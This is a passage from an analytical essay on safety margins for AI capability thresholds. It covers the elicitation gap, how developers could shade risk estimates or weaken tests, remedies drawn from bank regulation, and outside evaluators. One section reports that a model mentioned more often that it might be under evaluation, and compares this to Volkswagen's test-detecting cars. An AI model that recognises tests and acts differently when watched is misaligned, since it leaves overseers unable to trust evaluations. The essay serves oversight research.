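How far to correct is less clear, since there is always some way to get a little more out of a model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, sets the target at whatever a motivated bad actor could reach with comparable effort. It treats the right amount of effort as an open question, but calls putting in more than the attacker would "likely too conservative". Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy aimed at a similar level. It required researchers to test versions of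 the model without safety training, on the assumption that attackers might get past the safeguards or steal the weights, and to consider the scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use.

An attacker's effort hardly limits the token budget. In AISI's tests with up to 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, which almost any criminal could afford. A full evaluation costs more because it needs many tasks and repeats, but that isn't a good reason to test with fewer tokens than an attacker would use.

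AISI has also found a way to tell when a token budget is too small. In cybersecurity and software engineering, the tokens a model needs rise nearly in proportion to the time the task would take a skilled person. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long one millions, and a week's work billions. If a capability threshold concerns work that takes an expert a week, a model's failure with 10 million tokens is almost no evidence that it can't do the work. The variation around this trend is large, and AISI has tested it in only those two fields, so the equivalent for biology is unknown.

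### Why the remainder fits the trigger

After the correction, the remaining gap consists of whatever the testers failed to find and whatever users will add later. Testers express both in units of capability, such as hours of work, success rates or multiples of effective compute. The trigger is in the same units, so a developer can lower it by the expected size of the remaining gap without knowing how many terrorists there are. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues proposed such a "safety buffer", which would activate protective measures at capability levels below those currently thought hazardous.

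METR similarly allowed for later gains when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It extrapolated its time-horizon trend aggressively over the next six months and judged that, if trends held, further development would still pose a low risk from the threats it considered. It couldn't rule out a sudden break in the trend, and it relied partly on what OpenAI told it about elicitation.

The allowance for later gains should depend on how the developer releases the model. A company that runs the model on its own servers can retest it, add safeguards or withdraw it, so the allowance only has to cover gains made before the next test. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed up to six months between tests, using calendar time because the company had no metric for the size of the improvements. A company that publishes the weights can't take them back, and users can fine-tune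 the model for as long as anyone finds it useful. For such models, Raman and colleagues suggest thresholds well below human expert level, for example halfway to it. The available forecasts won't settle how large the allowance should be. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* tried to predict these gains as multiples of training compute, but warned that it contained a lot of guesswork.

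An allowance for the elicitation gap has to be added to the allowance for building safeguards. At tenfold growth a year, a fivefold gap equals more than eight months of progress, while a fourfold buffer provides about seven. If nobody corrects for the gap, the trigger goes off about five weeks after the model actually reaches the capability threshold. To cover both, the buffer would have to be 20-fold.

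Small test budgets also make capability growth look slower than it is. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, AISI's time horizons for hacking double every 67 to 91 days with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and every 40 to 50 days with 50 million. A regulator who used the smaller budget would expect a fourfold buffer, or two doublings, to last 134 to 182 days, but it would last only 80 to 100. Going from a 2-hour horizon to a 14-hour one takes nearly three doublings, so tests with the smaller budget would show a 14-hour horizon six to eight months after a model had it, a delay that would use up about all the warning a fourfold buffer gives.

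Allowing for the gap in the estimate instead means deciding which inputs to the risk model a more capable AI model would change. In the running example, the estimate is 2 attempts × 1/10,000 × 1/10. If the missing capability only raises the added chance of success, and raises it fivefold, the estimate becomes 1 in 10,000. If the better model also attracts twice as many groups and doubles the share of successful attacks that kill at least 1,000 people, the estimate becomes 1 in 2,500. The same measured gap can therefore lead to either estimate. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues make a third choice, changing the first two inputs but holding the harm per attack fixed. For biological attacks, they have no estimate to which an allowance could be applied.

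One good objection to the trigger is that effective compute is a crude unit for gains as uneven as those in the 2023 survey. A fivefold allowance might be far too large for one danger and far too small for another. A regulator can avoid most of this problem by setting a separate trigger for each danger, stated in the units of that danger's test and with the test conditions. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, argues more generally that a claim about capability without the elicitation to support it is only a claim about a testing configuration. For example, a trigger of three completed attacks out of ten means little unless it also specifies the number of tokens the model may use.

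The other objection is that attackers differ. Suppose one of the two groups in the running example has an expert who can fine-tune the model and get five times as much help from it, while the other group can only use the model unmodified. The estimated risk is then (5 + 1)/10,000 × 1/10, or about 1 in 17,000. Setting the trigger for the skilled group amounts to assuming both groups are skilled, which would put the risk at 1 in 10,000. This part of the gap belongs in the risk model because it concerns who the attackers are. Differences between attackers matter for fine-tuning and expert prompting, which take skill, and much less for token budgets that cost $10.

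### Counting the gap twice

Once testers have corrected a model's measured capability for the elicitation gap, the corrected figure goes into both the risk estimate and the comparison with the trigger, so the gap is counted only once. Double counting happens when nobody corrects the measurement and two people each add an allowance for the gap.

Suppose the analysts know that their tests understate effective compute fivefold, so they raise the whole risk curve fivefold, assuming risk is proportional to compute. The regulator corrects for the same gap by setting the trigger at a fifth of the capability threshold. Together, the two allowances correct for a 25-fold gap when the real one is fivefold. If compute grows tenfold a year, the trigger comes about 17 months earlier instead of eight. A model would need full safeguards at a true risk of 1 in 50,000, a fifth of the tolerance. If risk rises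 with the square of compute, and the analysts allow for that too, the two allowances amount to a factor of 625 in risk.

The overlap is hard to spot in real documents. Anterola and colleagues multiply harm by a factor that can exceed 1 when a developer publishes a model's weights, partly because users can then fine-tune the model, remove its safety features and build it into attack tools. A regulator who used their estimate and lowered the trigger to allow for fine-tuning after release would count the fine-tuning twice. Anterola and colleagues also warn that their cyber model is cautious about the number of attacks but already includes a higher success rate, so it isn't cautious in every respect. A regulator would have to check each input to find out which ones still needed an allowance.

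Anthropic's version 2.2 allowed for the gap through elicitation during testing, headroom in case someone modified or stole the model in the following months, and the informal forecasts that had replaced the sixfold buffer. Elicitation during testing covers what the model can already do, so it doesn't overlap with the other two. The headroom and the forecasts both concern later gains, and Anthropic gave no figure for either, so an outsider can't tell whether they cover the same months. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* had a similar problem with another developer, concluding only that its safety buffer "likely" refers to later enhancements, and asked for more detail.

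There is still a serious argument for making both allowances. The measured gaps are lower bounds, because McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple, easily reproduced methods and expect that more elaborate ones could raise scores further. If the real gap is 25-fold, a regulator who counts a fivefold gap twice gets the right answer by accident. The two allowances also fail for different reasons, since the allowance on the trigger is useless if the capability threshold is in the wrong place, and the allowance on the estimate is useless if the risk model is wrong. As with any early trigger, excess caution mostly means that safeguards begin a few months early.

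All of this supports a bigger allowance, but a regulator can put the whole allowance in the trigger instead of hiding half of it in the risk estimate. A regulator who suspects that a fivefold gap is really 25-fold can set the trigger 25-fold below the threshold and publish the reason. If the developer then shows, with larger budgets and better tools, that its tests miss only a factor of two, everyone can see how far the trigger should move back up. If half of the allowance is in the analysts' risk curve, the regulator may relax the trigger without ever learning about that half.

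## Can a developer game the margin?

A developer can game any of the margins if nobody can check its numbers. Every calculation so far assumes that the developer reports what its analysts and testers believe. But a developer that has already decided to release a model can work backwards from the limit to an estimate that passes. This is shading, which means choosing inputs or methods to get a lower estimate, whether deliberately or through motivated reasoning.

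Call the tolerance T, the factor k and the honest estimate r, meaning the number the analysts would give if nothing depended on it. The model passes if the reported estimate is at or below T ÷ k. If r is already that low, the developer has no reason to shade. Otherwise it reports T ÷ k, or slightly less for the sake of appearances, and has to shade by a factor of

k × r ÷ T.

In the running example, the honest estimate of 1 in 50,000 passes without a margin. A tenfold margin lowers the limit from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, so the developer would have to halve its estimate to pass. If the honest estimate equaled the original tolerance, the developer would have to understate it tenfold. Against a developer set on passing, a margin of k only multiplies the required understatement by k, whether the regulator inflates the estimate or tightens the tolerance.

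The margin still helps if there is a limit to how far a developer can shade its risk estimate. If a developer can shade by at most a factor of H without being caught, the riskiest model that passes has an honest estimate of H × T ÷ k, where T is the tolerance and k is the margin. With a tenfold margin and H = 3, that is 30% of the tolerance, which leaves a margin of about 3.3. With H = 10 no margin is left, and with H = 100 a model at ten times the tolerance can pass.

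Raising the factor to counter shading penalizes honest developers. Suppose the regulator expects tenfold shading and raises the factor to 100, which moves the limit to 1 in a million. An honest developer with a risk of 1 in 500,000 then fails, while a developer that shades tenfold passes with an actual risk of 1 in 100,000, five times the honest developer's. A larger factor also gives more developers a reason to shade. The developer in the running example had no reason to until the regulator added a margin.

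If many developers shaded their estimates down, the estimates would bunch just under the limit. A regulator with thousands of products to compare might notice, but only a handful of frontier models come out each year. A single low estimate isn't suspicious either, because the uncertainty that makes a margin necessary also leads honest developers to produce low estimates. With a spread of 1 order of magnitude, an honest estimate will be a tenth of the true risk or less about one time in six.

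### Small changes to each step

A developer could shade an estimate tenfold through small changes, each of which an expert could defend. In the cyber model by Anterola and colleagues, an attack with several stages succeeds only if every stage does, so its chance of success is the product of the stage probabilities, each conditional on the earlier stages succeeding.

Suppose analysts honestly think each stage of a hypothetical six-stage attack has a 60% chance of success. The whole attack then has a 4.7% chance. If they put each stage at 40% instead, their estimate for the whole attack falls to 0.41%. Lowering each stage by a factor of 1.5 lowers the product by a factor of 1.5⁶, or about 11, which is enough to cancel a tenfold margin. Few reviewers would call 40% dishonest for a stage that nobody has measured.

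With n stages, cancelling a factor of k means lowering each stage by the nth root of k.

| Margin to cancel | 3 stages | 6 stages | 10 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 44 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 2.0 |

The factor of 44 gives 95% cover at a spread of 1. A more detailed risk model is easier to bias downward, at least if the same people estimate every stage, because small reductions at each stage compound. But detail also makes a risk model easier to criticise. Compounding can also make an estimate far too high if nervous analysts round every stage up.

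Leaving out a method of attack can have a similar effect. Anterola and colleagues allow for attackers who can get into a network in more than one way, such as by tricking an employee or exploiting a software flaw. If the first method works 30% of the time and the second 20%, and the two are independent, the attacker gets in 44% of the time. An analyst who leaves out the second method lowers the estimate for this stage to 30%, again a factor of about 1.5, without changing any of the input probabilities.

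Added risk is even easier to understate, because it is the difference between two estimates. Suppose attackers succeed 5% of the time with a model and 4% without it, so the model adds 1 percentage point. If the developer reports 4.6% and 4.2%, it has changed each figure by less than a tenth of its value, but the reported added risk falls from 1 point to 0.4.

### Deceit and motivated reasoning

If a developer knowingly reports a false risk estimate, only the chance of getting caught limits how low that estimate can be. Motivated reasoning can't lower the estimate as far, because the analysts have to believe the result. They may check a high estimate more carefully than a low one, or choose the lower of two defensible inputs each time.

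A company can game the margin without anyone reporting a number they don't believe. Suppose equally competent teams would produce estimates for the model in the running example with a spread of 0.5 orders of magnitude around 1 in 50,000. Each team then has a 27% chance of estimating a risk at or below the tightened limit of 1 in 100,000. If the company accepts the first pass but asks a new team for an estimate after each failure, the model has a 62% chance of passing within three attempts.

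A bigger margin works well against repeated attempts. Raising the factor from ten to 50 cuts the chance of passing within three attempts to 7%. A developer willing to lie would just report a different number, but deceit tends to leave evidence, such as emails, two sets of calculations or an employee willing to talk. Investigators have little to find in cases of motivated reasoning, because the recorded judgements are sincere.

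Fixing the limit in advance keeps a company from rationalizing a looser one later, but as Koessler and colleagues point out, it also gives the company more reason to lower its risk estimate.

### What the developer can choose

Each place for the margin leaves the developer different choices.

| Place of the margin | How a developer could get past it | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | Choose low inputs, leave out scenarios, pick a favourable baseline, or give its evidence a generous grade if the factor depends on it | The reasoning, if the developer publishes it |
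| Tolerance | All of the above except grading the evidence, plus pressure on the regulator for a higher limit or a narrower definition of the catastrophe | The limit itself, and any change to it |
| Trigger | Choose easier tests, put less effort into them, or reword the threshold | The tests, if outsiders have access to the model, and the wording |

A margin on the tolerance exposes the developer's lobbying because the limit is public, but the margin still depends on the same risk estimate. A trigger avoids most of the guesswork about attackers, and outsiders can in principle repeat the tests. In practice, Anterola and colleagues find that companies often rely on internal tests, which makes it hard for others to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

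A developer can also lower a test result by putting less effort into the test. The AISI experiments with larger token budgets showed that a test with a small token budget can miss most of what a model can do, so a developer could get under a fourfold buffer by choosing a small budget and reporting the score accurately. In its 2024 review, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of having substantially underestimated its models was low. Nothing suggests that these omissions were deliberate, but an outsider who saw only the scores couldn't have known whether they were.

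Fixing the tests in advance would limit gaming. Anthropic originally did so, but dropped prespecified tests in version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in October 2024. According to the changelog in version 3.4, predefined tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Both reasons are good, but the change also lets the company choose its tests after seeing what the model can do.

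Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in 2026, shows how much such choices can matter. According to the model's system card, the report that accompanies a release, Anthropic ran only automated tests for chemical and biological risk. It left out expert red-teaming and trials of how much the model helps people because it considered Opus 4.8 no more capable than Claude Mythos Preview, which it had already judged to be below the upper biological threshold.

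The LessWrong post *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that this reasoning works only if Opus 4.8 is no better than Mythos Preview on every relevant ability, and the card reports two tests on which Opus 4.8 did better. In one, models predict how well genetic sequences will work, and Opus 4.8 scored 0.786 to Mythos Preview's 0.768.

That is a small lead. Anthropic had found two other measures that it thought separated recent models more clearly, and Mythos Preview led on both. Anthropic reported the old and new measures together and kept the old ones for its official benchmarks, which was the honest choice. If it had published only the new ones, readers would not have seen the awkward result, and Anthropic could have justified the change on technical grounds.

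A company can also have no threshold for a particular danger. Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic put off deciding on a cyber threshold in version 2.2 of its policy and dropped the category in version 3.0, although it still tests for cyber capabilities. OpenAI's "High" cyber threshold depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on additional expected harm, so the same model could reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's.

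### Banks that estimate their own risk

Bank regulators already apply a margin to self-reported risk. In 1996, the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, agreed to let banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they need against trading losses. Each bank estimates its value at risk, which these rules define as the loss it expects to exceed in only 1% of ten-day periods. The bank must then hold capital of at least three times its average estimate over the previous 60 trading days, or its latest estimate if that is higher.

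The multiplier of three is a margin on the estimate, and supervisors could raise it to four for a bank with a poor record. They compared each bank's daily losses with its forecasts over 250 trading days. A bank with accurate forecasts would expect losses to exceed them on two or three days, and ten or more such days raised the multiplier to four. But the multiplier also increased the reward for understating risk, since a bank that lowered its average estimate by $1 million reduced its required capital by $3 million.

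Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng found in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017) that large banks' trading losses exceeded the banks' own forecasts more often in the quarter after their equity fell. The effect was stronger when the whole financial system was under stress. Equity often falls when markets are volatile, so some banks could have missed their forecasts without deliberately underreporting risk. The researchers tested this using a step in the penalty schedule where the benefit of underreporting changes abruptly, and the result supported the explanation that banks were underreporting risk to save capital.

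Later rules extended internal models to loans, and supervisors could compare the predictions with actual defaults. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig used loan-level data from Germany, where banks adopted the model-based approach in stages. The banks underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Loans made under the model-based approach defaulted more often than loans under the older approach, even though the banks had assigned them lower risk for capital purposes.

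The banks also charged higher interest on those loans, which suggests that their loan officers knew about the extra risk. Of the three studies, this one comes closest to separating deceit from honest error, because it compares what a bank told its supervisor with how it priced the same loans.

In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), Matthew Plosser and João Santos compared US banks' estimates of the chance that a borrower will default. They used large loans shared by several banks, so a consistent gap between banks' estimates couldn't come from lending to different borrowers. Banks with less capital gave lower estimates, and the differences reached about 1 percentage point across a portfolio.

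If a borrower really has a 2% chance of default, an underestimate of 1 percentage point halves the reported risk. That is far less than a tenfold understatement, and a multiplier of three would cover it. But banks had much less room to understate risk than AI developers do. Banks make thousands of loans, defaults show up within a few years, and supervisors can compare one bank's estimate with another's. Catastrophic risk from AI has no such record, so the H in the reporting model could be much larger for AI developers. Bank regulators have since set minimums for the capital requirements that banks can calculate with their own models.

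The comparison between banks and AI developers is less clear on incentives. A bank saves some capital whenever it lowers its risk estimate, while an AI developer under a pass-or-fail rule gains nothing from lowering the estimate for a model already well below the limit. But if a model is just above the limit, a small reduction could determine whether the developer can release it.

### Cars that recognised the test

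In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in its diesel cars that recognised an official emissions test and ran the full emissions controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. A tenfold margin on the emissions limit would not have stopped this, because the engineers only had to make the cars clean enough for the test. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road with portable equipment.

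Carmakers also found ways to improve their results within the rules. The European fuel consumption test of the time, for example, let them choose favourable tyres and test conditions. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found that the gap between official and real-world fuel consumption for new European cars grew from about 9% in 2001 to about 40% in the mid-2010s. A 50% margin on fuel consumption would have covered that gap. The Volkswagen figures measure something different, but the difference in size fits the distinction between legal optimisation and fraud.

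An AI model might learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it, whereas carmakers had to program their cars to do so. In *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Opus 4.8 mentioned more often than recent models that it might be under evaluation. Anthropic responded by testing the model in internal use and in simulated settings that Anthropic thought the model couldn't tell from real ones. Mowshowitz read this as an admission that the ordinary tests were mostly useless. A developer can therefore benefit from a misleading test without having arranged it, and must then decide how thoroughly to check whether its tests are misleading.

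### A biological threshold with new wording

Anthropic's upper threshold for chemical and biological weapons is the clearest AI example of a developer changing the terms of its own trigger. The lower threshold covers help for people with basic technical training. The upper one covers novel weapons, and Anthropic has worded it in several ways.

Anthropic added the upper threshold in version 2.1 of its policy, in March 2025. According to the changelog, it covered models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Version 3.0, the February 2026 rewrite, apparently broadened this from states to threat actors in general, such as moderately resourced, expert-backed teams. That wording appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on 2 April, and the changelog lists no change to this threshold between versions 3.0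 and 3.1. Version 3.3 replaced the wording on 26 May, and the July version kept the change.

| | Version 3.1 | Version 3.3 | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help from the model | Significantly helps attackers create or obtain, and deploy, a weapon | Replaces scarce expertise across the whole process, where a team would otherwise need one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists | Harder to reach |
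| Attackers | For example, moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Unclear |
| Scale of harm | Far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Easier to reach |
| Comparison | None stated | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Prevents newer models from shrinking the measured help |

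According to the changelog, the new wording is meant "to better track the threat model of concern". In the Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic prints the old and new versions side by side and says the change clarifies what it had always meant. It adds that its past arguments that models hadn't crossed the old threshold would also show that they hadn't crossed the new one.

On this reading, the old wording was too vague to use. "Significantly help" could cover a model that merely saves experts reading time, which isn't what an upper threshold is for. The new test is whether the model removes the shortage of top specialists, the barrier that Anthropic thinks protects the world. Anthropic also had limited reason to avoid the threshold, because its own commitments there are fairly modest. It would extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more uses of the model, and advise policymakers.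 The much stricter measures in the same row, including security against well-resourced attackers, are recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic doesn't promise to follow alone.

Mowshowitz argues that the change loosens the policy because the new threshold is strictly harder to cross, and that calling it a clarification is misleading. He thinks the need for top specialists is only one of many barriers to making such a weapon, and that a well-funded state might manage with second-tier virologists. He also doubts that a model has to help with the whole process to be dangerous. Still, he thinks Anthropic knows what it is doing, and he can see why someone might take its new position.

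Calling the new threshold "strictly" harder to meet goes too far, because it covers weapons on the scale of COVID-19, while the old one required something far worse. But for current models the kind of help decides the matter, and that part did become harder to meet. Anthropic's argument that any model below the old threshold is also below the new one doesn't show otherwise, because that would also be true if the new threshold were harder to cross. To show that the change was neutral, Anthropic would have to argue that any model which crossed the old threshold would also cross the new one.

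The system cards suggest that some models might not. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.8 would give limited help to attackers who couldn't already develop such weapons, but was uncertain how much it might speed up those with existing expertise. That uncertainty would have been central under the old wording, which used expert-backed teams as an example, but it matters much less under the new wording.

Two weeks after the change, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5. Its system card says that the model, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic nevertheless judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the upper threshold, though it called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. The quoted description is close to the wording of the old threshold. It doesn't prove that Mythos 5 would have met that threshold, because it doesn't give the scale of the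 harm, but Anthropic would have had to argue its case on scale. Anthropic later found that Claude Opus 5.5 did not reach the upper threshold either.

The timing fits both readings. Anthropic was presumably already testing Mythos 5 when it changed the wording. A company often notices that a rule is vague only when a new model makes the vagueness matter, which is also when it has most to gain from a convenient interpretation. Outsiders can check how the change affected the margin, though not what Anthropic originally meant. Because a buffer is measured from the threshold, raising the threshold also raises the trigger, even if the buffer stays the same.

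Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research also rose twice in 2026. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which could mean doubling either AI progress or researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 specified progress, the more demanding of the two. Anthropic said on its website that this didn't significantly change the substance of the policy, but its changelog listed "some substantive changes" to the definition.

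Version 3.4, in July, then required progress to be double the fastest sustained rate Anthropic had seen without significant help from AI, as well as double the rate it would expect without that help. It also required further acceleration to be likely, not just possible. Anthropic said it wanted to exclude cases where AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes, leaving overall progress constant.

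As Mowshowitz observed of version 3.0, Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so the policy depends on trust in the company. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust that oversees Anthropic's mission. The company publishes each new version with a list of changes, so critics could compare the wordings. But Mowshowitz, who follows these policies closely, says he hadn't noticed version 3.3 until he read the system card.

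### Do capability thresholds solve the problem?

Koessler and colleagues list the incentive to skew risk estimates among their main objections to risk thresholds. The estimates are uncertain and partly subjective, so a company can produce the result it wants with "an added veneer of plausibility". The incentive is strongest when the estimate directly decides whether a model goes ahead. If the estimate only helps to set a capability threshold, its effect on that decision is less obvious, but the company can still see it. A developer that expects its next model to add 1 in 2,000 to each attack's chance of success has a reason to argue now for a higher threshold.

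They reply that regulators can verify the estimates or regulate how companies produce them. Regulators could require companies to use more assessors, with more varied backgrounds and from outside the company. They could also require companies to divide a risk into steps and give each step to different people. For a biological attack, one group might estimate how much a model helps with forming a plan, another with acquiring the pathogen, and others with growing, preparing and releasing it. No assessor would then see the total or know how far to lower an estimate for the model to pass.

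Splitting the attack-chain estimates among independent assessors prevents coordinated shading but doesn't remove a shared bias. If five assessors each tend to be wrong by a factor of 1.5, but are too high as often as too low, many of the errors cancel, and the product of their estimates is typically wrong by a factor of about 2.5. If all five estimates are too low by a factor of 1.5, perhaps because the developer chose and paid the assessors, the product is too low by a factor of 7.6. The developer may also still decide which steps and kinds of attack the assessors consider.

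Verification is more direct but demands more of the regulator. Koessler and colleagues accept that a regulator may have to produce its own risk estimates because companies have an incentive to report low numbers. The regulator would have to do this without knowing the model as well as the developer does.

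## What would make a margin harder to game?

A regulator could learn about a model from outsiders who work inside the company. It could also reduce what the developer gains from a low risk estimate, for example by penalising a poor forecasting record or by treating missing evidence as a reason for safeguards. Each remedy works better for some placements of the margin than for others.

### Outsiders inside the company

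In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-level access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. It also reports that Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted text.

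A reviewer reduces H, the factor by which a developer can understate risk without getting caught. With a tenfold margin, cutting H from 100 to 3 lowers the risk of the most dangerous model that can pass from ten times the tolerance to 30% of it. Access to the test records helps most with a margin on the trigger, because a reviewer who can read them will notice if the developer tested with a small token budget. It helps less with a margin on the number of attackers, because METR has no special knowledge of terrorists, and some of the company's evidence about misuse is presumably in customer data that METR can't see.

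METR has already publicly disagreed with Anthropic, in its November review of whether the July models had crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. Five days later, Anthropic declared that it had reached its threshold. The review may not have caused that declaration, since Anthropic had warned investors three days before METR published.

Reviewers elsewhere have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and Reuters reports that evaluators at its level of access need approval to publish. So the specialist reviewer for the danger in the running example has the weakest publication rights. Anthropic has said it will consider expanding those rights after the review.

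Companies also choose their own reviewers. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, has a joint business group with the company, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has published an open letter against such ties. A reviewer that hopes to sell its client other services has a reason to accept a low estimate.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged. For example, Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. The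 first assessments focus on whether models work against their developers and on safeguards during training and internal use, so they will do little to check an estimate of biological misuse by customers.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only if a risk report covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version omits information that an outside safety researcher would consider important. The rule refers to models, and Anthropic's November declaration concerned its research as a whole, so it isn't clear that the declaration makes a review compulsory. The trust that oversees Anthropic's mission can also request a review, and it must approve the reviewers. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether the risk assessment is adequate.

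The EU code goes further, requiring signatories to bring in independent evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one already on the market, or they have searched and found no qualified evaluator.

Review also has to cover the estimates that a company throws away. In the running example, a company that could commission up to three estimates and stop when one passed had a 62% chance of getting under the tightened limit. If it had to commission and report all three, and the regulator used the median, the chance would fall to 18%. This doesn't help if all three teams share the same bias.

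### A factor that rises with a poor record

Bank supervisors can raise a bank's multiplier for a poor forecasting record because a year of daily forecasts is enough to judge its accuracy. The multiplier starts to rise when losses exceed the forecast on five days in a year. The chance of reaching five is about 11% for an accurate bank, whose losses exceed its forecasts on 1% of days, and 87% for a bank whose losses exceed them on 3% of days.

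Nobody can score forecasts of catastrophe this way. If a model's risk is 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of a decade without an attack is 99.9%. If the true risk is a hundred times higher, the chance is still 90%, so a regulator can learn almost nothing from ten years without an attack about which number is right. Without other evidence, it would take about 30,000 years with no attacks to show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 a year.

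The steps in the estimate are easier to check. The developer in the running example expects two serious attempts a year. If that is right and attempts are independent, a year with nine or more would occur less than once in 4,000 years, so a count of nine by the security services would be strong evidence against the forecast. Developers could also forecast how long hired experts will take to get past their filters, or how much an outside team with a larger token budget will raise their test scores. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), staff had to forecast how a model would do on the same tasks at the next round of testing. The forecasts were informal, but Anthropic aimed to improve them until it could rely on them in judging risk.

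Suppose a developer gives 90% ranges for 20 such quantities each year. If the ranges are honest and the errors independent, five or more true values will fall outside them in only about 4% of years. If the ranges contain the truth only half the time, as in the overconfidence example earlier, this will happen in more than 99% of years. In that example, the factor needed for 95% cover rose from 7 to about 100. A regulator could announce beforehand that five or more misses in a year will raise the factor accordingly, and one year of scoring would usually distinguish an honest developer from an overconfident one.

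This remedy suits a margin on the estimate or the tolerance, and it catches sincere optimism as well as deceit. But a developer could take care with the forecasts that someone will score and bias the rest in its own favour, such as the chance that a successful attack kills at least 1,000 people. Accuracy on the scored steps may also be weak evidence of accuracy on the others, since short-run accuracy in the forecasting tournament had almost no correlation with views on long-run risk. The penalty also gives developers a reason to widen their ranges until they are useless, so a scoring rule has to penalise width as well as misses. Some counts will be wrong because the security services don't detect every attempt.

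### A floor under the estimate

In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on an "output floor" for banks that use their own risk models. A bank's models can't reduce its risk-weighted assets, the total that determines how much capital it must hold, below 72.5% of what a standard formula gives. If the formula gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €50 billion, the bank has to hold capital against €72.5 billion. Once a bank's estimate is below the floor, lowering it further doesn't reduce the capital it must hold.

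An AI regulator could copy this by publishing a standard risk calculation. In the running example, suppose the developer supplies only the added chance of success, 1 in 10,000, and the regulator fixes the other inputs at ten attempts a year, with one success in ten large enough to count. The standard estimate is then 1 in 10,000 a year. If the regulator sets a floor at half of that, the developer can't use an estimate below 1 in 20,000, whatever its analysts think about the number of attackers. A tenfold margin would raise that minimum to 1 in 2,000, so the developer would need safeguards that cut the risk by 80%. Without the floor, the developer could use its own estimate of 1 in 50,000 and would need to cut the risk by only half.

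The floor limits shading on every input that the regulator sets, including the number of attempts, which governments are better placed to judge. It does not correct a test result that the developer has pushed down. It also weakens the reward for research, because a developer that proves its risk is far below the floor gets no credit.

A bigger problem is writing the standard formula. Bank supervisors could draw on decades of loan defaults. For AI, the nearest equivalent is the cyber model by Anterola and colleagues, who describe their inputs as their own illustrative judgements. They assume that AI doesn't help defenders. If AI helped them enough to cancel three-quarters of the added harm from common crimes such as phishing, the estimated harm from public access to one of the most capable models would fall from $67.9 billion a year to $30.7 billion. Both figures are far above the paper's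 $1 billion reference limit, so a floor would hold back public release on either assumption.

In the same model, to stay below $1 billion, a developer that restricts access would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. Anterola and colleagues treat this as a target for auditors, who would need to know how often identity checks admit the wrong people, how often users get past the filters and how well the company protects the weights. Much of that evidence may not be public. Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to set any number for biological attacks, so a floor in the running example would be as invented as the other inputs.

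A wrong standard also puts the same error into every company's estimate. If the regulator specifies ten attempts a year when the figure should be fifty, all the developers near the floor will understate the risk.

### Making the developer prove its case

Under an ordinary rule, a developer that runs a weak test and finds nothing can release the model. A reversed burden of proof removes that advantage. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy applied one to models that the company couldn't show were far enough below a capability threshold. To clear a model, the company had to make a compelling case that it had mapped the likely threats, provide strong evidence that the model lacked the relevant skills, and explain the test results. If it couldn't, it had to apply the stronger safeguards and then check that the model didn't need the next level up.

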